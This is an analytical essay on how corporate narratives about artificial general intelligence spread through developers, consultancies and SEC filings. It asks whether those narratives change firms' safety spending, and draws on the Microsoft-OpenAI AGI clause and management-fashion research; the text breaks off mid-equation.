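# How corporate AGI narratives spread and what they do to firms' safety investment

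## What AGI and safety investment mean inside a company

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models say they are trying to build it, and some technology executives say it is close or already here. Consultancies, business media and software vendors repeat these claims to managers in other industries, who then have to decide whether and how to respond. An AGI narrative is a story told by or to firms about when AGI will arrive, what it will change and who must act.

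Corporate AGI narratives matter for safety because the people who hear them also decide how much their firms will spend, and how long they will delay products, to reduce harm from AI. A firm that takes AGI seriously might test its systems more thoroughly and hold back a risky product. Or it might publish some principles, appoint a committee and otherwise carry on as before. The evidence on which of these happens, and when, is partial, partly because companies use terms such as "AGI" and "safety investment" loosely.

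### One word, several tests

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over nearly any industrial or military task that needs a human mind. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he gave this definition in a discussion of international security. Few people noticed. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shane Legg came up with the same phrase independently in the early 2000s and put it on the front page of the first business plan for DeepMind, which he cofounded in 2010 (now Google DeepMind). From then on, AGI was a corporate goal as well as a research term.

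OpenAI gave a much-quoted definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based on paid work, so a program that excelled at mathematics but could do little else would not qualify. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "most" allows for some jobs that the system does badly. OpenAI did not specify in the charter whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or who decides when a system qualifies.

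In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind chose a psychological standard for AGI. According to Kahn, their scheme compares a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. The system must at least match the median adult on all ten. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had proposed something similar in 2025, but with a well-educated adult as the standard. The highest-scoring model then was OpenAI's GPT-5, at 57%. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so the figure is now useful mainly as an example of how such a score works.

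Meta prefers the word "superintelligence" to AGI. Its 2026 annual report (the Form 10-K that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) defines this as AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026). On an earnings call in July 2025, Meta gave investors a stronger definition, AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). The word has no agreed formal definition, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, though people generally use it for something well beyond AGI.

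Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also uses "superintelligence" in a way that sounds much more like a product. When Meta (2026) announced its results in January, he looked forward to advancing "personal superintelligence" for people around the world. In the April announcement (Meta, 2026), he was "on track to deliver" it to billions of them. A machine that outthinks everybody could turn out to be the same thing as an assistant for everyone with a phone, but a manager who has seen the word used only for the assistant could reasonably think it is the name of a consumer service.

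A single company can hold two definitions of AGI at once. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the public wording of those terms. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle who owned what. According to documents reported on by The Information in December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They changed the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent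 of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

The profit test was sensible because OpenAI stood to regain valuable rights by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft needed a test that was harder to dispute than "most economically valuable work". But the profit test and the charter's definition can give opposite results. If competition kept profits thin, an agent that did most office jobs better than people would meet the charter's definition but might never meet the contract's. A trading program that earned $100 billion and could do nothing else would not meet the charter's definition or cover Google DeepMind's ten faculties, but it might still satisfy the contract's reported wording.

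An executive therefore learns little from a bare statement that AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made headlines in March 2026 by saying "I think we've achieved AGI". A podcast host had asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and, as Kahn notes, Huang added that the business would not have to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers would accept this as a test of AGI.

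The word "AGI" is vague, but there is substance behind it. In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In its quarterly report to the SEC, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Meta warns that AI is exposing security flaws at "unprecedented speed and scale", possibly faster than firms can fix them. So researchers who study an idea as a management fashion, a fairly short-lived shared belief about what good management requires, are describing how the belief spreads, and it may well be true.

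### Developers and adopters

A developer is a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their day. Examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. An adopter buys or uses AI that others built, such as a bank whose staff draft letters with a chatbot or a hospital that licenses software to read scans. Some companies are both, including Meta, which trains its own models and also deploys third-party AI tools.

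The two control different things, so safety work can mean different things for each. A developer can change the model. It chooses the training data, tests what the model can do before release, guards the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and decides whether to release the model. Much of this work concerns very large-scale harm. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, and also mentions alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

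An adopter usually cannot change the model itself, but decides where staff may use it, what data it can reach, who checks its output and when to switch it off. Companies usually call these policies and controls responsible AI. They typically worry about giving a customer a false answer, leaking confidential data, unfairly refusing credit or breaking the law.

The two kinds of safety work overlap somewhat, especially once an adopter gives AI agents access to its own computers, but evidence about one does not carry over to the other. A bank can run an excellent responsible AI programme without affecting whether the model it licenses could help somebody make a pathogen, and a developer's pathogen tests don't show whether the bank's letters are accurate. This is easy to miss in surveys, because there are only a handful of developers and almost all the companies in any broad survey will be adopters.

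### Five forms of safety investment

Safety investment is what a firm gives up in order to reduce harm from AI. It comes in five forms:

- Money. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises "significant use" of the resources of the company's Foundation for work with others on the risks that AI introduces, such as defences against new pathogens.
- Staff. A developer might assign twenty engineers to do nothing but try to make a new model misbehave before customers get it.
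- Computing power. If a developer reserves a tenth of its chips for safety experiments, it has fewer left for training the next model and for serving people who pay.
- Authority to stop a project. OpenAI undertook in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and without somebody who can invoke it such a promise has little force.
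- Accepted delay. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for some months because it was unsure what the release would do. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from each one.

Outsiders ask most readily about the money a company spends on safety, but spending is a poor guide to other forms of safety investment, partly because of how it is accounted for. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $17.7 billion on research and development, and it expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. Its income statement divides costs into four categories (cost of revenue, research and development, marketing and sales, general and administrative), and safety spending is spread across them in proportions that a reader cannot work out. When Meta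 discusses safety costs, it groups them with privacy, security, and the review of content and advertising. Most of that effort seems to go into fighting scams, spam and abuse on Facebook and Instagram, which has little to do with testing a frontier model. Meta also counts some of the outside services it buys for "platform integrity" under marketing and sales.

Growth in a safety budget can also mislead, because total research spending may be growing faster. Meta's research and development spending rose 46% in a year. If a developer's research spending grew at that rate and its safety budget rose by 20%, it could truthfully announce a large increase even though safety's share of research spending had fallen by nearly a fifth.

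Developers also dispute the boundary between safety and capabilities work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of its strategy, called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss the two separately, since the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The argument has some merit, because a safety team with access only to weak models would probably miss what strong ones can do. But it is also convenient for developers, because it lets them count almost any spending on a better model partly as spending on safety. OpenAI proposed that safety progress should rise relative to capability progress, but this measure compares results, which budgets don't record.

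Company accounts barely record the authority to stop a launch or the cost of delaying one. A veto costs nothing until somebody uses it, and then it costs the company lost sales. Three people who can stop a launch may well represent a larger investment than a department of sixty that writes advice. If an adopter postpones a customer chatbot by two months to check its answers, the delay might be its most expensive safety decision of the year, yet it would not appear in the budget. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects until they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Such a pause could cost more than any safety team, but so far it is only an expectation, without the kind of numerical trigger that OpenAI suggested in 2018.

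### A chain of four links

For AGI talk to change safety practice, four things have to happen in turn.

1. Developers tell a story. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) calls AGI a "rallying cry" for leading labs, one that guides their research plans and their marketing.
2. Intermediaries pass it on. The research and advisory firm Gartner, for instance, sells its clients a tool for judging rival AGI forecasts; Gartner's *The AGI Claims Navigator* (2025) maps levels of confidence in those forecasts to specific planning actions.
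3. Firms adopt something in response, such as a software licence, a policy, a committee or a new job title.
4. Safety practice changes, or it does not.

Researchers have measured the first link most directly, at least in written records. The Motley Fool searched SEC filings from January 2023 to mid-October 2026 for five terms, including "AGI" and "superintelligence". It counted only uses where a company was discussing its own business, and found 29 companies. The count is reliable for filings but leaves out podcasts, blog posts and conference talks, where executives speak more freely.

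There are many documents on the second link but hardly any measurements of its effect. Gartner's tool shows that there is a market for advice about AGI, but the tool's public description includes no figure for how many clients changed a plan because of it.

The third link can be partly measured, because firms report what they adopt and which risks they see. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, and the share that mention AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages are generic or give little detail about what the company is doing about the risk. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that by 2024 every industry in the S&P 500 had made some disclosure about AI. These figures count statements about AI in general, so they do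 not show that anybody was responding to a story about AGI. A company can also add a paragraph on AI risk on its lawyers' advice without changing anything else.

On the fourth link, surveys of adopters and outside assessments of developers record some safety practices at particular moments. As of late 2026, no study has come to light that joins the links, for example by comparing firms that heard a great deal of AGI talk with similar firms that heard little, and tracking what each then did about safety. Such a study would be hard to do well because better models probably drive both the talk and the safety work. A firm might tighten its controls after an agent makes an expensive mistake, in the same month that its chief executive returns from a conference on AGI. New laws and lawsuits can have the same effect. The argument for how the links connect therefore relies on an analogy with earlier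 management fashions such as total quality management, a programme of continuous quality improvement that many firms adopted in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers compared what those firms formally adopted with what they did, and measured the gap, which they call decoupling.

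## What companies say about AGI and where they say it

Several developers say openly that they intend to build AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, based on their public statements and their answers to the institute's 2024 safety survey. OpenAI's original mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. Aguirre notes that in more recent documents the company has changed this to "build" AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could have fulfilled its original mission by helping someone else build AGI well, as its charter envisaged, but the newer wording requires it to build AGI itself.

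Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI" instead. Anyone who searches for "AGI" will therefore miss much of what he says on the subject.

Chief executives also disagree about when AGI arrives. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on a podcast in June 2025 that AGI was possible shortly after 2030, according to The Motley Fool. Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6, 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved.

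### Two essays by chief executives

Predictions like these can have effects even if they turn out wrong. The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a future technology change what people do now. If investors and engineers believe AGI is coming, they put money and careers into it, which makes it more likely to come.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the broader concept of a sociotechnical imaginary in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. That is, many people share the vision, institutions back it, and leaders keep repeating it in public. Jasanoff and Kim were writing about nations, and democratic governments answer to voters for the futures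 they promote.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applied both ideas to companies by comparing two essays from the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and very confident. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is roughly ten times as long, and he hedges a good deal. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both essays, even though the two men run competing companies and have reasons to sound different.

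Barkett describes a pattern called self-exemption, in which a writer distances himself from AGI hype and then produces some. Amodei first explains that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI because he did not want to sound like a propagandist, and that he is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then describes a future in which AI has cured most infectious diseases, eliminated most cancer, doubled the human lifespan and raised incomes in poor countries to the current American level. The evidence for Altman is weaker. Barkett cites a sentence in which Altman concedes that the new age will bring "extremely high-stakes challenges", but Altman is acknowledging risk there, not disclaiming the role of prophet.

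Both men also present AI as the next stage of history, which Barkett calls teleological naturalization. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and says the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of rival research programmes and enormous bets by investors as "deep learning worked". Amodei applies the idea to politics, writing that rule of law and democracy are where humanity "was already headed" and that AI offers a way to get there faster. Barkett reads this as a claim of inevitability, although Amodei's phrase is "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

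Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for admitting a problem and immediately explaining why it won't be serious. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then replies, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do," and adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei argues in more detail. He names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and a shortage of data. He then guesses that AI could make biological discovery at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, and is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time. Barkett objects that these numbers aren't based on a model and make a guess look like a calculation. That seems right, though Amodei does call it a guess, and a reader who disagrees with him can at least dispute the five limits.

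Finally, both writers imply that their companies are indispensable. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and both use a "we" that can mean humanity in one sentence and the company in another. Amodei names Anthropic only twice. But if AI is going to cure most diseases, somebody has to build it, and neither essay suggests who else might.

Barkett points out that the essays don't discuss a future in which AI development goes more slowly or other institutions lead it. An executive who accepted this picture could still pay for testing and a safety team, but would have little reason to consider delay, since delaying would seem pointless if AGI is coming anyway. This is an inference from the texts, and Altman has elsewhere allowed for pauses to solve safety problems.

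Barkett acknowledges that the essays are attempts to establish a shared vision and that, without data on readers, the study can't show whether anyone came to share it. The sample is also only two texts, which Barkett chose partly because they were of the same kind. Barkett attributes their resemblance mainly to the position the two companies occupy, but allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of it. A good test would be to look for the same moves in essays about AI by people who don't run AI companies, such as university scientists. If the moves appeared there too, they would probably be common in optimistic essays generally and have little to do with corporate authority.

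### Can anyone check the promises?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary technology hype. Ordinary hype is short-lived because expectations rise and then people adjust them when the product appears or fails to appear. Deep hype consists of promises that civilisation itself will change, at some undefined time, in ways that are "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Because nobody can refute these promises, they can hold attention and investment for much longer.

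Companies' claims about AGI work partly because they are vague. When nobody has settled what a technology is for or how it will make money, different investors can each back their own version of it, and its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment. Someone promising insulin, which has a settled use, would find this much harder. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this vagueness suits venture capital, which funds companies with no immediate profits in the hope of enormous later ones. In this account, "sociotechnical fictions" keep the investment going. These are imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers.

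The events of 2026 weaken the claim that nobody can check AGI promises, at least for promises about capabilities. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He said it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, prove unsolved theorems, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. By late 2026, AI models had settled famous open problems in mathematics and often handled day-long software tasks. People can still argue about "most relevant fields", but they can check items on his list against what models have done. Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as lacking technical feasibility, which looks much less plausible now than it did in 2025.

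Altman's forecast is less precise. In an essay published on September 23, 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, it would arrive between March 2030 and June 2038.

The idea of deep hype fits claims about what AGI will do for society much better than it fits forecasts of AI capabilities. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. Since people disagree about whether it has arrived, they can't say when the 5 to 10 years began, and a critic in 2035 might be told that they had only just started. Most promises of general prosperity have no deadline. So when executives hear that AGI will transform their industry by some date, the claim usually combines a capability forecast, which has lately done well, with a social forecast that hardly anyone has been able to test.

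### Sales pitch or sincere forecast

Barkett accepts the view, which a sceptic from economics or management might hold, that the executives' essays are good for business because talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. But Barkett considers this explanation incomplete, because by writing the essays the executives also help to create the role of steward of humanity's future, which they then occupy.

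The other possibility is that companies believe what they say about AGI. Bloomberg Law reports that American and Chinese technology companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and talent in the three years after the release of ChatGPT, increasingly with AGI as the stated goal. This spending does not show that they believe in AGI in particular, because most of it would also pay off if AI were merely very useful. Sincere belief and financial motive are also compatible, since a person can believe a forecast that raises the value of their shares.

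Private forecasts would be the best evidence for distinguishing sincere AGI forecasts from strategic ones. If a company's internal plans assumed AGI in 2035 while its chief executive told investors 2028, that would look like strategy, while the same date in both places would suggest sincerity. Researchers could also collect dated public forecasts and check whether the timelines get shorter just before a company raises money. Other useful evidence would be whether executives say the same thing to regulators, staff and customers, and whether they admit it when a predicted date passes without AGI. Bets that pay off only if AGI arrives would be especially informative, but few exist.

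A developer's safety spending is some evidence of whether it believes what it says about AGI. A developer that expected AGI within two years and thought it dangerous would have strong reasons to prepare, so a bold forecast alongside a small safety programme should raise doubts. This combination would not prove insincerity, because a company might believe its forecast and still feel unable to slow down while its competitors carried on.

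For a company that only buys AI, whether a forecast is right matters more than the speaker's motive. A chip maker has an obvious interest in saying that AGI has arrived, but its customers can't infer from this what GPT-6 Astra can do in their accounts department, which they can find out by trying it.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

For almost seven years, money depended on the term "AGI" because some of Microsoft's rights under its agreements with OpenAI would end when AGI arrived. The two companies kept changing which rights would end and who would decide that AGI had arrived. The table is based on the public wording and press reports that Willison collected and on OpenAI's announcements.

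| Date | What depended on AGI | How the parties would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence, which covered some "pre-AGI technologies" | No public test beyond OpenAI's charter |
| 2023 (reported December 2024) | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
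| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | No test needed |

Accounts of the 2023 test differ slightly. In the version Willison quotes, AGI would arrive "only when" the systems could generate the profits. In The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the system also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so a trading program that earned $100 billion but could do little else would have failed. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft's rights looked safe for years under either version.

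The October 2025 agreement already made AGI less important. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still had good reasons to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had reasons to resist, though Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have benefited from a real breakthrough.

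On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with new terms, which OpenAI (2026) said were meant to provide "long-term clarity". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

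The new payment terms offer some evidence of whether the companies took AGI seriously, because a mistake could have cost either of them billions. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have kept paying until the panel verified AGI, however long that took. Microsoft gave that up for payments through 2030 that no declaration could cut short. Taken by itself, this would have been a poor exchange for a company that was sure AGI was decades away, so Microsoft may have seen a real chance of a declaration before 2030. But the deal also ended Microsoft's own revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and OpenAI had reason to want an end date and a cap even if AGI was far off. Either company might also have been less worried about AGI than about a long lawsuit over what the word meant, and the new terms do not require a definition.

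### Counting AGI in company filings

Companies other than AGI developers hardly mention AGI in their formal reports. In November 2026, the Motley Fool, which sells investment advice, published the AGI Disclosure Index, a count of SEC filings that used any of five terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". The filings include annual reports, quarterly reports and 8-Ks, which companies use to announce news.

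Of 515 companies in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, two indexes of large listed companies, 437 (85%) mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026. Only Meta used any of the AGI terms. The count leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that talk about AGI most, because neither was in either index.

Of the 29 companies that have used AGI language in any type of filing since 2023, only seven belong to the two indexes. Of those seven, only Meta used it in a 2026 annual report, so the other six must have used it in an earlier year or in another kind of filing. The remaining 22 companies (76%) are outside the indexes. A small company may have more to gain from a term that catches investors' attention, but the totals don't show whether these 22 were selling something related to AGI, investing in AGI or warning about it.

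The number of companies using AGI language is small but growing quickly. Eight companies began using it in the 30 months to the end of June 2025, and another 21 began in the following fifteen and a half months, roughly five times the earlier rate. Better models are one likely reason. Another may be that Meta adopted "superintelligence" as a slogan in the summer of 2025, since the index counts that word together with AGI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covered more than 7,000 companies that file annual reports, and 29 would be about 0.4% of them.

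Fourteen of the 29 companies (48%) describe AGI as an opportunity and six (21%) describe it as a risk. At least nine describe it as neither, perhaps because they mention it only in passing or in connection with a contract. In annual reports, by contrast, companies seem to be treating AI in general more as a risk. Bloomberg Government found that S&P 500 companies increasingly mentioned AI in the risk factors section between fiscal years 2019 and 2024.

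The type of document probably explains some of the difference. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and found around two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive, with bad news left out. Companies often attach press releases to this form. For example, an earnings release filed this way in July 2025 included Mark Zuckerberg's line "I'm excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world."

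Search terms also affect the totals. Strategically AI's *What Fortune 100 Companies Actually Say About AI* reports that 90 of 94 companies, or 96%, mentioned AI in their latest annual reports. That is higher than The Motley Fool's 85%, no doubt partly because the companies are larger, but also because the search included phrases such as "machine learning" and "predictive models". A bank that mentioned the predictive models it had used to score loans for twenty years would count. The AGI index has the opposite weakness, since its terms would miss a company that wrote about "powerful AI" or "human-level AI".

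Talk of AI on earnings calls is rising fast. Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026) put mentions in August at about 2.7 times the previous year's level. This figure is second-hand, from a newsletter, and it counts mentions, so the rise could come from the same companies talking about AI more often. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly refer to AI when they discuss productivity on calls, even though its effect is not clear in aggregate data. No comparable count of "AGI" on earnings calls has come to light, nor has a count of "agentic AI" in filings with a published method. Either would help to show whether AGI is spreading as a separate idea or only as part of the general talk about AI.

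### Why filings are more cautious than interviews

Alphabet allows a clear comparison between speech and filings. Its subsidiary Google DeepMind says it is trying to build AGI, and in June 2025 Pichai gave his rough date for AGI. Yet Alphabet's next annual report, filed in 2026, contained none of the five terms where it discussed the company's own business. The comparison is less clear for Nvidia, because its financial year ends in January and its 2026 report came out before Huang's announcements in March and September.

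Under American law, investors can sue over an executive's misleading statement wherever it was made, including on a podcast, provided that the statement mattered to investors and the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a suit of this general kind, in which shareholders allege that Microsoft's leaders kept promoting its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company was falling behind other developers.

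Filings carry extra legal risks. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify annual and quarterly reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. When a company sells new shares, it often makes its latest annual report part of the offer, and buyers can then sue the company over a serious misstatement without proving that it was intentional. Lawyers review each sentence of a filing with this in mind, but nobody does that for what an executive says in a long podcast interview. Earnings releases fall in between because companies normally "furnish" them to the SEC instead of "filing" them, which removes one of the grounds for a suit. This may be why a phrase like "personal superintelligence" appears there first.

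The law also gives companies more protection for forecasts than for statements of fact. A 1995 act shields them from private suits over many predictions if the predictions are labeled as such and come with specific warnings about what could go wrong. "We expect AGI after 2030" could qualify, but "AGI has arrived" could not, because it is a claim about the present. Courts tend to dismiss vague enthusiasm as something no reasonable investor would rely on. AGI has so many definitions that the term might well count as vague, but a company's lawyer has little to gain from testing that in court.

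The same caution can also favour disclosure, because a company can be sued for leaving out a serious known risk. Lawyers therefore often prefer to include a paragraph on any danger that might later come up in court. Almost none of the 515 large companies wrote such a paragraph about AGI in 2026. Their lawyers may have thought AGI too remote or too ill-defined to matter to investors, or may have assumed that the existing warnings about AI covered it. A reader can't tell from the filing which explanation is right, or whether a company's directors privately expect AGI by 2028 or have never discussed it.

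## Management fashion, and whether AGI is one

A company can act on talk about AGI without using the term in a filing. Its managers might hear a forecast at a conference, assume that competitors have heard it too, and start an AI programme to avoid falling behind. Organisation theorists were studying decisions like this long before ChatGPT, because managers often have to adopt a new method before anyone can measure its effects.

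According to *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), shareholders, employees and others with a stake in a firm expect its managers to pursue important goals by the most efficient means, which Abrahamson calls a norm of rationality, and to keep finding newer and better methods, which he calls a norm of progress. Often nobody knows which methods are most efficient, or even which goals matter most, so managers have to settle for looking rational, which they can do by using techniques that the people around them already believe in. A manager who ignores these techniques risks losing those people's support, and one who keeps the same technique for twenty years may look out of date even if it works.

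Managers need a steady supply of new techniques, and fashion setters such as consultancies, gurus, business media and business schools compete to provide it. A technique often begins with a manager who has a problem to solve. Fashion setters then select a few of the many techniques on offer, guessing what managers will soon want. They write a case for using each one, called its rhetoric, and spread it through magazines, books and courses. They try to do this before their competitors, because a fashion setter who arrives late looks like a follower and loses its audience.

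The rhetoric has to persuade managers that their firm has a serious shortcoming and that the technique is the best way to fix it. Some fashion setters press the need for change by threatening managers with ruin and tempting them with stardom. To promote the technique, they may point to a few successful companies. American firms were told to use quality circles, groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product, because Japanese firms had used them during Japan's economic boom. Other fashions have had much better support. A solid body of research backed job enrichment, which gives workers more varied and responsible tasks.

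In a 1991 article, Abrahamson compared managers' tastes to tastes in clothing. By 1996 he had come to think that psychological motives for following a fashion, such as wanting to seem original without seeming strange, compete with practical ones. New technology or foreign competition can open a real gap between what a firm achieves and what it needs to achieve, and managers who follow a fashion may be trying to learn how to close it.

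### The rise and fall of quality circles

Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted them. But a survey published in 1988 indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about quality circles also rose quickly until 1983, then fell back to its old level by 1986.

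Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in a second article, *Management Fashion*, studied what people wrote about quality circles over this cycle. The writing was emotional and enthusiastic while the fashion was rising, and became more reasoned and qualified as it declined. They call this pattern "superstitious" learning, which means drawing confident lessons from a weak link between what people did and what happened. Most of the careful analysis appears too late for most adopters to use in their decision. Spell (1999), in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, found a similar delay among researchers. The five fashions he traced, including quality circles and performance-related pay, appeared in the popular press before the academic literature.

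A fall in media coverage does not always mean that firms have given up a technique. *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts* (Aksom, 2022) argues that a popular technique can become routine, so that firms keep using it after the press moves on. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of early benefits for workers. Company churches and company towns soon went out of fashion, but paid holidays became so normal that people no longer think of them as a management technique. If the business press loses interest in AGI in 2028, researchers will need data on what firms do to tell whether they have dropped the idea or made it routine.

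### Useful innovations, imitation and hype

Useful ideas can also spread without fashion. In theories Abrahamson called "efficient-choice", firms adopt an innovation when they have good reason to expect it to be profitable, and early adopters' results help persuade the rest. On this view, unprofitable innovations should not spread.

The same innovation can spread in both ways at different times. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) discusses the multi-divisional company, in which each main line of business has its own division. This structure makes most sense for firms in several lines of business, and from the 1940s to the 1960s those were the firms that tended to adopt it. After that the correlation disappeared, which suggests that later adopters had other reasons.

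One such reason is imitation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations copy one another when they are unsure what to aim for or how to achieve it. This needs no fashion setters, since a hospital can copy the hospital across town. In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) tested the idea on buyers' choice of investment bank as adviser in 539 acquisitions. Buyers copied common choices, choices made by certain kinds of firm, and choices that had turned out well. When uncertainty was higher, they copied common choices more, but they did not copy successful ones more.

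Garud, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Hype in entrepreneurial settings*, describe hype as a rapidly intensifying shared vision of the future. Entrepreneurs can set it off with exciting claims before they have shown that a product works or makes money. Hype differs from a management fashion because it is usually about a product or a company rather than how to run a company. It can contribute to a fashion if consultants start telling managers how to respond to the new product.

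Users can also correct hype when they are able to test the claims. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) reports that Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's release. Anyone could try the chatbot, so people taught one another what it could and couldn't do, and the wildest predictions lost ground. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) attributes the hype about chatbots to privileged insiders and a media frenzy. The two accounts are compatible if insiders started the hype and users later moderated it. But people can't test a future AGI, so claims about it don't get the same check.

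### A bandwagon of five firms

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, modelled how the number of adopters can itself put pressure on other firms. Some firms fear looking odd if they hold out. Others fear that the innovation will turn out to be a success and leave them with below-average results. In the model, a firm adopts if *B* is greater than zero, where

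*B* = *I* + (*A* × *n*).

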